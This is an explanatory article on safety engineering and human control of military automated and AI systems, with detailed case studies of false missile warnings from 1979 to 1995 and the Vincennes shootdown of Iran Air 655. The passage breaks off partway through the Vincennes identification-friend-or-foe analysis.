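# Safety engineering for military AI and human communication channels in crises

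## Fail-safe design, human control and crisis hotlines: the basic ideas

Armed forces rely on automated systems to warn of missile attack, identify aircraft and select targets, and they are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to many of these systems. All such systems sometimes make errors, and two safeguards limit the consequences. Safety engineering means designing a system so that its faults cause as little harm as possible. Crisis communication channels let governments and militaries check what is happening, explain it, or stop it before a mistake leads to war.

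Safety engineering and crisis hotlines both address the danger that an automated system's error during a crisis will be mistaken for a deliberate attack. A drone might stray over a border, or a battery might fire at an aircraft that was no threat. People on the other side see the drone or the missile but not the software fault behind it, and an explanation may not reassure them, because a government that had attacked on purpose might also call the attack a malfunction. This worry predates AI. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes an American working paper of December 1962 which warned that accidents and unauthorised acts could look deliberate, and that a sudden, unexplained military change could provoke a hasty and disproportionate response. AI adds time pressure. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, notes that AI does not yet run nuclear launch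 systems in India or Pakistan, but expects its spread through their conventional forces to shorten the time leaders have to decide.

### Escalation by mistake

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Governments often escalate on purpose, but they can also do so accidentally or inadvertently.

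Accidental escalation means that a conflict grows because of an act nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. Suppose a software fault sends a navy's armed patrol boat off course in a narrow strait, the boat fires on a rival country's coastguard cutter, and the rival sinks a ship in reply. Inadvertent escalation means that a conflict grows because one side reads a deliberate act as more threatening than the other side intended. Suppose instead that the boat works properly and its commanders order it to trail the rival's submarines, only to record how they sound. The submarines carry nuclear missiles, and the rival's leaders conclude that the boat's navy is preparing to destroy them.

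Accidents and misjudgments have escalated wars without any AI. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. In 1950, the advance of the United States and its allies into North Korea brought China into the war, a possibility they had dismissed.

Deterrence does little to prevent inadvertent or accidental escalation, since nobody chose to escalate. For inadvertent escalation, *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends that governments learn where the other side's thresholds lie and explain their own, though few like to reveal what they most fear losing. For accidents, it recommends reliable machinery, sound procedures and competent operators, which make accidents rarer but don't eliminate them. The monograph also describes a mixed case, important for automated warning,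 in which a government deliberately retaliates for an attack that never took place.

A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair objection to the more alarmist scenarios. It is weaker against the mixed case, in which a leader goes to war in response to a false report, because that war has been authorised.

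### Faults, safe states and backups

Engineers start from the hazard, a condition that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A loaded launcher pointed at a busy air route is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. They then ask what the system should do when part of it fails. In a fail-safe design, a fault puts the system in the state that does the least harm, usually by stopping it. For example, a railway signal that loses power turns red. A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced function, because stopping would be worse.

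American nuclear command is fail-operational. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, with at least one always ready to take off within minutes.

Designs of both kinds rely on redundancy, meaning more than one component for the same job. US missile warning compares two sources that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines at launch, and ground radars detect the missiles in flight. Using different principles is meant to avoid a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or corrupts several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

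Suppose, for illustration, that each of two sensors raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the sensors are independent, both raise false alarms on the same day about once in a million days. If they share a computer that falsely triggers both alarms on one day in ten thousand, joint false alarms become about a hundred times more likely, and better sensors would not prevent the ones the computer causes. The false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 gave engineers real cases to study.

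Requiring two sensors to agree before anyone acts reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, and no setting eliminates both. If each sensor misses one real attack in a hundred, a system that requires both to agree will miss about two in a hundred.

A weapon often has no state that is safe for everyone. Suppose the radar software of an air-defence battery guarding a city begins to show aircraft that do not exist. If the battery shuts down, it cannot kill an airliner's passengers, but the city has no defence against the next real missile. If it stays on, it still defends the city but endangers every pilot nearby. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, helps the crew but does not resolve the problem, because an aircraft that stays silent may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The Carnegie Endowment (2019)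 finds the same dilemma at the top of the nuclear chain of command, where a president under time pressure might fail to respond to a real attack or might order a nuclear response to a false warning.

Not every weapon is so awkward. A reconnaissance drone that loses its radio link can usually turn for home.

### People in, on and out of the loop

The obvious response is to put a person in charge of the choice. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual act, as with an old-fashioned sea mine.

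These labels describe a person's authority but not whether the person has the time or information to use it. Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully, so human judgement has to enter earlier, when people certify the system for use. Cummings flew fighters for the US Navy as computers were taking over the cockpit, and recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that pilots had accidents because they were unsure whether they or the computer had control.

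Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, further weakens human approval as a safeguard. When a system is right nearly every time, its operators come to see checking as wasted effort, so they approve the rare wrong answer as quickly as the rest. An operator whose only view of the sky is the machine's own screen is also not an independent safeguard, because a fault in the display causes both the machine and the human check to fail.

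### The time budget

How much a human check is worth depends on how long the human has. Decision time is what remains for judgement after other steps have used their share:

*decision time = warning time − (detection + processing + communication)*

Warning time here means the time between a launch and the last moment when it is still useful to begin a response. The best-known worked example is *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which describes minute by minute what would follow a Russian missile launch if the president wanted to fire American land-based missiles before they could be hit.

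| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the signal and report their confidence in it |
| 4–9 | Staff contact the president and whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | A commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates; ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 |
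| 17–22 | The order goes out, and launch crews authenticate it and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The last useful moment to begin firing is minute 22. Detection takes one minute, processing takes three, and communication takes eleven (six to reach and brief the president and five to send the order to the crews). This leaves 22 − 1 − 3 − 11 = 7 minutes.

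Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes to decide at best. His estimate may differ from Blair's partly because they count different things as deciding. By Blair's own figures, a president who waits for the radars before choosing could have as little as two minutes left. The radars are worth having as an independent second sensor, but waiting for them uses up most of the time for thought.

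Shorter missile flights can leave leaders no time to deliberate. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could reach the United States in about ten minutes, which is as long as Blair's steps before deliberation take. NTI estimates that a missile would take about seven minutes from Pakistan to New Delhi and under six from India to Islamabad. In *Early Warning in South Asia*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated that flights between the two countries could last as little as 300 seconds. At best, radar or satellites would then give enough time to confirm that the signal was genuine, but leaders would have no time to consult. Any response would have to be automatic and settled in advance. If that response were a launch on warning, they saw a significant likelihood that false alarms would cause an accidental nuclear war.

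AI could reduce processing time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that AI may improve detection and analysis, but that some automation may shorten the time for verification and political judgement. Faster processing gives the decision-maker more time only if the time saved isn't lost elsewhere, and an adversary's faster weapons cut the warning time itself.

A government can also change the deadline. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing at minute 35 or later, after the first explosions, so the seven-minute limit comes from the wish to use the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. The Carnegie Endowment proposes letting the president order a delayed response, an option it calls "decide under attack". This would relieve the time pressure, provided the command system survived to transmit the order.

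### Why learned models are hard to assure

Programmers write conventional software as explicit rules that engineers can check against a specification, a statement of what the program must do in every case. Training produces a learned model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody writes a rule for "hostile aircraft".

Without a complete specification, engineers have nothing definite to test the whole model against, but they can still test narrower claims, such as whether a classifier recognises one type of missile at certain ranges in certain weather. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, insists that assessments of military AI address specific uses, because abstract evaluation establishes very little. It also says that no evidence shows such systems meet even rudimentary safety engineering principles.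 Since militaries classify their results, outsiders cannot tell whether this evidence is secret or doesn't exist.

Performance also falls on inputs unlike the training examples. Militaries publish few of their failures, so Cummings studied self-driving cars in San Francisco. She attributes half of the 2023 crashes to possible false detections, in which the car braked for an obstacle that was not there and the driver behind ran into it. She infers this from the pattern of rear-end collisions, so the exact share is uncertain. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% came from missed objects and 7% from bad plans. Designers had anticipated only the last two kinds of failure, and the others, which were behind 83% of the crashes, emerged once the cars were on real roads.

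One crash shows how a fail-safe response can go wrong. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked and hit her, failed to detect that she was now underneath it, and moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe thing for a faulty car to do. (Cummings is also scathing about language models, but there she relies on GPT-4-era tests that newer systems have overtaken. The crash record does not depend on them.)

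In war, a model must also cope with an enemy who can study what fools it and choose decoys, camouflage, jamming and false signals accordingly. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) accept that many civilian engineering methods are mature, but want them validated under adversarial and contested conditions before anyone trusts them in weapons. They also note that militaries buy hardware over decades, while AI models may need updates within hours. Evidence about last month's model may therefore not apply to the current one.

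Much therefore depends on test and evaluation, the trials and analysis by which a military decides whether a system works well enough to field. Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges, because simulation alone would miss the failures nobody thought to simulate. The AI Now Institute favours a moratorium on military AI until the assurances exist. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that in arms inspections, experts could tell apart two outwardly identical missiles by their neutron emissions. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will behave harmfully, and neither proposal offers a substitute.

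Engineers can avoid part of the problem with run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. This works well when the limit is on something an ordinary instrument can measure, such as altitude or speed. But a monitor meant to stop an air-defence battery from firing at airliners would have to recognise an airliner, which may require another learned model.

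### Channels and what they carry

Governments and militaries need a way to talk to each other when engineering fails. A hotline is a standing, tested link between them, reserved for urgent messages. *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) maps the known links between nuclear-armed states, including several that have lapsed or that nobody seems to have used.

The first hotline between the leaders of nuclear rivals was the Washington-Moscow link of 1963. Such hotlines are useful because a head of government has the authority to explain an accident, promise restraint and ensure that the promise is kept. However, they convey detail poorly. Miller points out that they bypass the normal policy process and can leave out most of the government and the military, including the people most likely to know which unit fired and why.

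A military hotline connects defence ministries or senior commanders, such as NATO's top commander in Europe and the chief of the Russian General Staff. Officers can use it to say where forces are or that nobody ordered a particular shot, but they cannot make political concessions for their governments.

Deconfliction lines operate at a still lower, working level. They keep forces in the same area from colliding or firing on each other, and they carry times, routes and positions. The line between American and Russian forces in Syria began as an unsecured telephone line and a Google e-mail account, and it worked for a time. Such lines convey intent poorly. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) recounts how Russia used the line to tell American troops to leave a position ahead of an attack. The Americans replied that they were staying. Although the equipment worked throughout, the Russian side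 misread the reply, went ahead with the attack and suffered dozens of casualties.

Staff at notification centres exchange routine, standard messages, such as advance notice of a missile test, so that radar crews on the other side can recognise the launch as a test. Steins cites the daily exchanges between the American and Russian centres as good practice. A centre can report an accident only after it has happened, and its forms leave little room for argument or reassurance.

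Any of these links can fail for human reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022) observes that a government may not pick up the phone. An answer may also be a lie, or a forgery now that software can imitate a leader's voice and face. The institute's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) recommends using the links regularly in calm periods, because habit builds trust. Steins proposes tying messages to actions that the other side can verify. This comes closer to solving the original problem, that an honest explanation and a false one can read alike.

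Limited time constrains all of them. Blair's timeline includes no call to Moscow, and a call, with translation and the wait for a reply, would use up part of the president's seven minutes.

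## False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 1995

Four false alarms, two in the American warning system and two in Moscow's, show what sensors, engineering and people can do when there are only minutes to respond. The American cases are much better documented because the US government has since released many of its officials' memos from the time. Accounts of the Moscow alarms, in 1983 and 1995, rely heavily on what participants later told journalists.

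### The conference calls

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed data from American missile-warning sensors and sent its results to three other command posts. These were Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and the Pentagon's backup command post in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts.

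When the data suggested a launch, officers at the four posts joined a telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the system (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers decided whether the data showed a threat. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first measures to protect aircraft and command posts. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

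Officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. Only four alarms in those eighteen months reached the second level. Two came from real objects, a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and missiles from a Soviet training launch in March 1980. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible paths of one of the Soviet missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

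William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call when a falling rocket body set off a false warning at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. A single radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that, under the rules, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track. Odom found it chilling to think about how to use the four or five minutes left. He could have connected the president instantly, but the data were too uncertain to support a decision.

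### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The attack was a test scenario that had entered the live warning system, which automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown told Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong. Their direct feeds showed satellites and radars working normally and detecting no launches. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to rule out an attack.

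By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that none had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions only a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown had reports from the commands themselves, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

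The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that staff were using attack-simulation software to test new computers when the software's output somehow crossed into the live display. It says newspapers distorted this by blaming a technician for loading the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

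No one appears to have told Moscow during the alarm. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to Carter about the danger, especially troubled by press reports that America's top leaders had not known of the warning at the time. The reply, which called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", did not come until 4 December. In a State Department (1979) memo, the Soviet specialist Marshal Shulman asked whether Americans would not worry too if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. He also said such alerts were not rare and the complacency about them disturbed him.

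### The failed chip, June 1980

The next false warning came on 28 May 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and one at the Pentagon's backup centre briefly showed 9,000. The only response was a technical inquiry. The false numbers returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June and lasted longer. The timings below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter.

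| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200; its duty officer then calls a display conference and, later, a threat assessment conference |
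| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed nothing, and the sensors' direct feeds were also blank. The missile counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. At one point the Pentagon's display listed 220 missiles as having already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were false.

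The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference largely to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling the conference also triggered protective measures, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. In Washington, the president's emergency aircraft taxied into position and waited, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

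Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then called back to say 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive placed the story in November 1979. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits a call at three in the morning. Duty officers had worked out within minutes that the warning was false, but if Gates is right, that conclusion was slow to reach Brzezinski.

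The false numbers came from a minicomputer that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To check that the lines worked, it constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see the warnings that appeared to come from them.

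After the first alarm, programmers installed software to catch a repeat. On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. The new software missed it, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time officers did not escalate the alarm to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The diagnosis remained slightly uncertain. An engineering analysis traced the fault to the chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again, a sentence Carter marked with an exclamation mark.

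### The repairs

To keep test data out of the live system, NORAD built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, a working equivalent of the Cheyenne Mountain computers. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the cost at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The facility opened in September 1980, after test data had entered the live system twice more, on 5 and 6 March. The second time, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that staff recognised both errors immediately.

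NORAD replaced the zero-filled attack warnings with ordinary line tests, so that a corrupted digit could no longer turn a test into an attack warning. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short code from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, something changed on the way. This check cannot catch errors introduced before the code is calculated, so NORAD also added programs that traced each message throughout its preparation. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to others, and an alarm sounded whenever a real warning went out.

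The procedures changed too. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The new rule, set out in NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, required him to wait for NORAD's assessment or for data directly from the sensors. This made false alerts less likely, but it would have left the bombers slightly less time to escape a real attack.

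GAO judged the 1979 and 1980 computer failures preventable, but said no system could cover every exception, such as a test missile on an unusual path. In 1985 it reported that false events were still occurring.

The two senators also wanted one command to judge whether an attack was under way and another to manage the response, because both jobs would have to be done under enormous pressure. Practice has since moved the other way. According to Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group, Strategic Command, which briefs the president on nuclear options, has become more central to assessing the attack. Its commander might start by calling the president's mobile phone.

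### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Soviet leaders had reason to fear a surprise attack. Their radars and satellites could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, but the American Pershing II missiles soon to arrive in Europe could hit the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Relations were also at a low point after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September.

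Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile leaving a base in the United States. Four more reports followed, and the computers gave the alarm their highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether it was genuine.

By Petrov's own account, colleagues watching the satellite's optical picture could see no missiles, though procedure gave priority to the computer. Ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the radars' horizon. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only recently. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The radars never detected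 anything. Investigators concluded that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

In the last of the four cases, the equipment worked. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it climbing steeply from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American missile submarines might patrol. Officers had to consider whether it was a single missile meant to explode high above Russia and blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

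The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who had perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond. Meanwhile, trackers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. The next day Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had consulted his military chiefs through it.

Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The US-Russian notification centres carried notices of the two countries' own missile tests and did not cover this rocket. A better radar would not have corrected the error, because radar cannot show who launched a rocket or why.

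### What an alarm is worth

How likely is an alarm to be real? Bayes' rule gives the answer by combining the reliability of the sensor with the prior, the chance of an attack before anyone has seen the alarm:

*P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)*

Suppose that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm every 1,000 days. Over a billion days, the sensor would detect attacks on 990 of the 1,000 days when they happened. It would also raise about a million false alarms. Attacks are so rare that even with a sensor this good, only 990 of 1,000,990 alarms, or about 0.1%, would be real.

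If a second, independent sensor also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the first sensor's false alarms, it will confirm 980 of the 990 real attacks and 10,000 of the million false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is about ninety times as high as with the first sensor alone, but still only about 9% (980 ÷ 10,980).

A common-mode failure removes this gain. If the fault behind the first alarm always triggers the second, all million false alarms are confirmed, and the chance of a real attack falls back to 0.1%. Even if only one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, about 109,000 pass the second check and the chance is below 1%. The chip caused this kind of failure in June 1980, when screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both showed an attack because the same minicomputer supplied them.

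An officer learns far more when a second sensor detects nothing. The second sensor misses only 10 of the 990 attacks that the first detects, but it also detects nothing in 990,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, so the chance that the attack is real drops to about one in 100,000. American officers were in roughly this position in 1979 and 1980.

The prior probability of an attack matters just as much. If a grave crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same single sensor would be real about half the time, and an alarm from two agreeing sensors would be real 99% of the time. A failed chip would produce the same false numbers in a crisis as on a quiet night, but an officer would have far more reason to believe them during the crisis.

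### Did human judgement prevent a war?

American officials credited people with keeping the false alarms from escalating. Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that the Pentagon had built human safeguards into the system and that there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to an irretrievable act. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the June alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' errors. But a scientist at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, told UPI (2019) that during the earlier alarm, in 1979, the military's computer network had come "damn close" to taking the country to war.

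The officers judged well, but they had good evidence. In both American cases, direct feeds from satellites and radars contradicted the false displays. Without those feeds, the officers would have had little to go on except a strange pattern of numbers. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the engineers who gave the command posts a second connection to the sensors. People also acted on the errors, as when a duty officer, correctly following his orders, sent the bomber crews to their aircraft.

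Four false alarms also cannot show that people can tell false alarms from real ones. An officer who dismissed every alarm without checking would have been right all four times, but would also have dismissed a real attack. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. The senators wondered whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data.

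The record of false alarms also has a selection effect. If one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, few people would be left to study the others, so any history of false alarms contains only those that ended safely. Even without this effect, the record is short. If each of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a 50% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 6% chance that all four ended safely.

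The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism about the November 1979 alarm to low tension between the superpowers. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the outcome might have been worse if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if a crisis had already made officials anxious. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape kept the Pentagon from facing deeper faults in the design of the command system. The refusal to pay for a separate test computer until after the accident supports this view.

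Petrov's case best supports human judgement, because he had no radar data to rely on. People who want humans to control the use of nuclear weapons, as the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that they should, often cite him. He used knowledge that the software lacked about what a real attack would probably look like. But his reasoning could have failed, because an attack meant to blind the other side's command system might well start with a few missiles. Russian officers had to consider that possibility in 1995. A rule that required radar confirmation would also have stopped the alarm, whoever was on duty.

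It isn't clear that a different report from Petrov would have led to a launch. He could not order one himself, and his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have fired on a satellite warning alone. But the leadership was ill, suspicious and afraid of a first strike, and would have had less time to doubt the warning if an officer had reported that the attack was real. Few Soviet records that could settle the question are open.

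The 1995 alarm went higher, reaching President Yeltsin, but it may have been less dangerous. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Sceptics reply that relations with Washington were good, that the radar had detected only one rocket, and that Russian satellites watching the American missile fields would have shown no launches. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, which gave him a political reason to make his use of the briefcase sound dramatic.

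## Two airliners shot down by air defence crews, 1988 and 2020

No one fired in response to the false missile warnings of 1979 to 1995. Air defence crews have less time and keep their missiles ready to launch, and two crews mistook an airliner for an attacker. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's sensors were accurate, but the crew misreported what they showed. On 8 January 2020 a crew from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crew did not know that their radar was pointing the wrong way.

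### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The ship's crew expected an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, and commanders afterwards reminded captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Crews had standing orders to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and it entered Iranian waters during the fight.

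Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team reconstructed the encounter from the Vincennes's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Times below are local, and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What people did |
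|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft over Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away, at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reports the same aircraft; its track number changes |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The Vincennes sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 |
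| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship proposes to fire at 20 miles; the task force commander agrees but wants a warning first |
| 10:22 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | The aircraft reaches 20 miles and the captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The Sides sends a last warning; Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending and decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key at 10:24:05; the first missile hits at 10:24:43, at 13,500 feet |

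The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late and was about three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway, but the flight was otherwise normal. A separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, also found that the aircraft had flown like an airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*.

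Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim another that books and equipment fell off the desks.

### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

Between 29 and 12 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed more than 5,000 feet. Yet from about 15 miles, a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator kept announcing that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. This was almost the opposite of automation bias, because the machine's data were correct and the officers trusted a colleague instead.

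Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he expects. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have mistaken the falling range for altitude, or that listeners might have taken his ranges for altitudes. Several crew members remembered seeing 7,800 feet. Aegis recorded the aircraft near that altitude as it fell after the missiles hit it.

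The display made the mistake harder to catch. The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers used could not show live altitude, which appeared only as a number on the smaller readouts at individual consoles. Anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to read the number twice and compare. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had a readout in front of him, but he passed on the reports without checking it. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

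Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably did not decide whether Rogers fired, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crist's view fits the sequence of events better, because Rogers had let the aircraft pass 20 miles for lack of electronic evidence of an attack, and the report that it was diving was the main new information he received before he fired. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

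### The wrong code and a reused number

The F-14 label came from an identification friend or foe (IFF) error. Military aircraft can reply to IFF signals in Mode II or Mode III, while airliners use Mode III. Flight 655 sent only Mode III. The operator who reported the Mode II code had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not change as the aircraft moved. For almost 90 seconds, it was still set to receive replies from the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode II code, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

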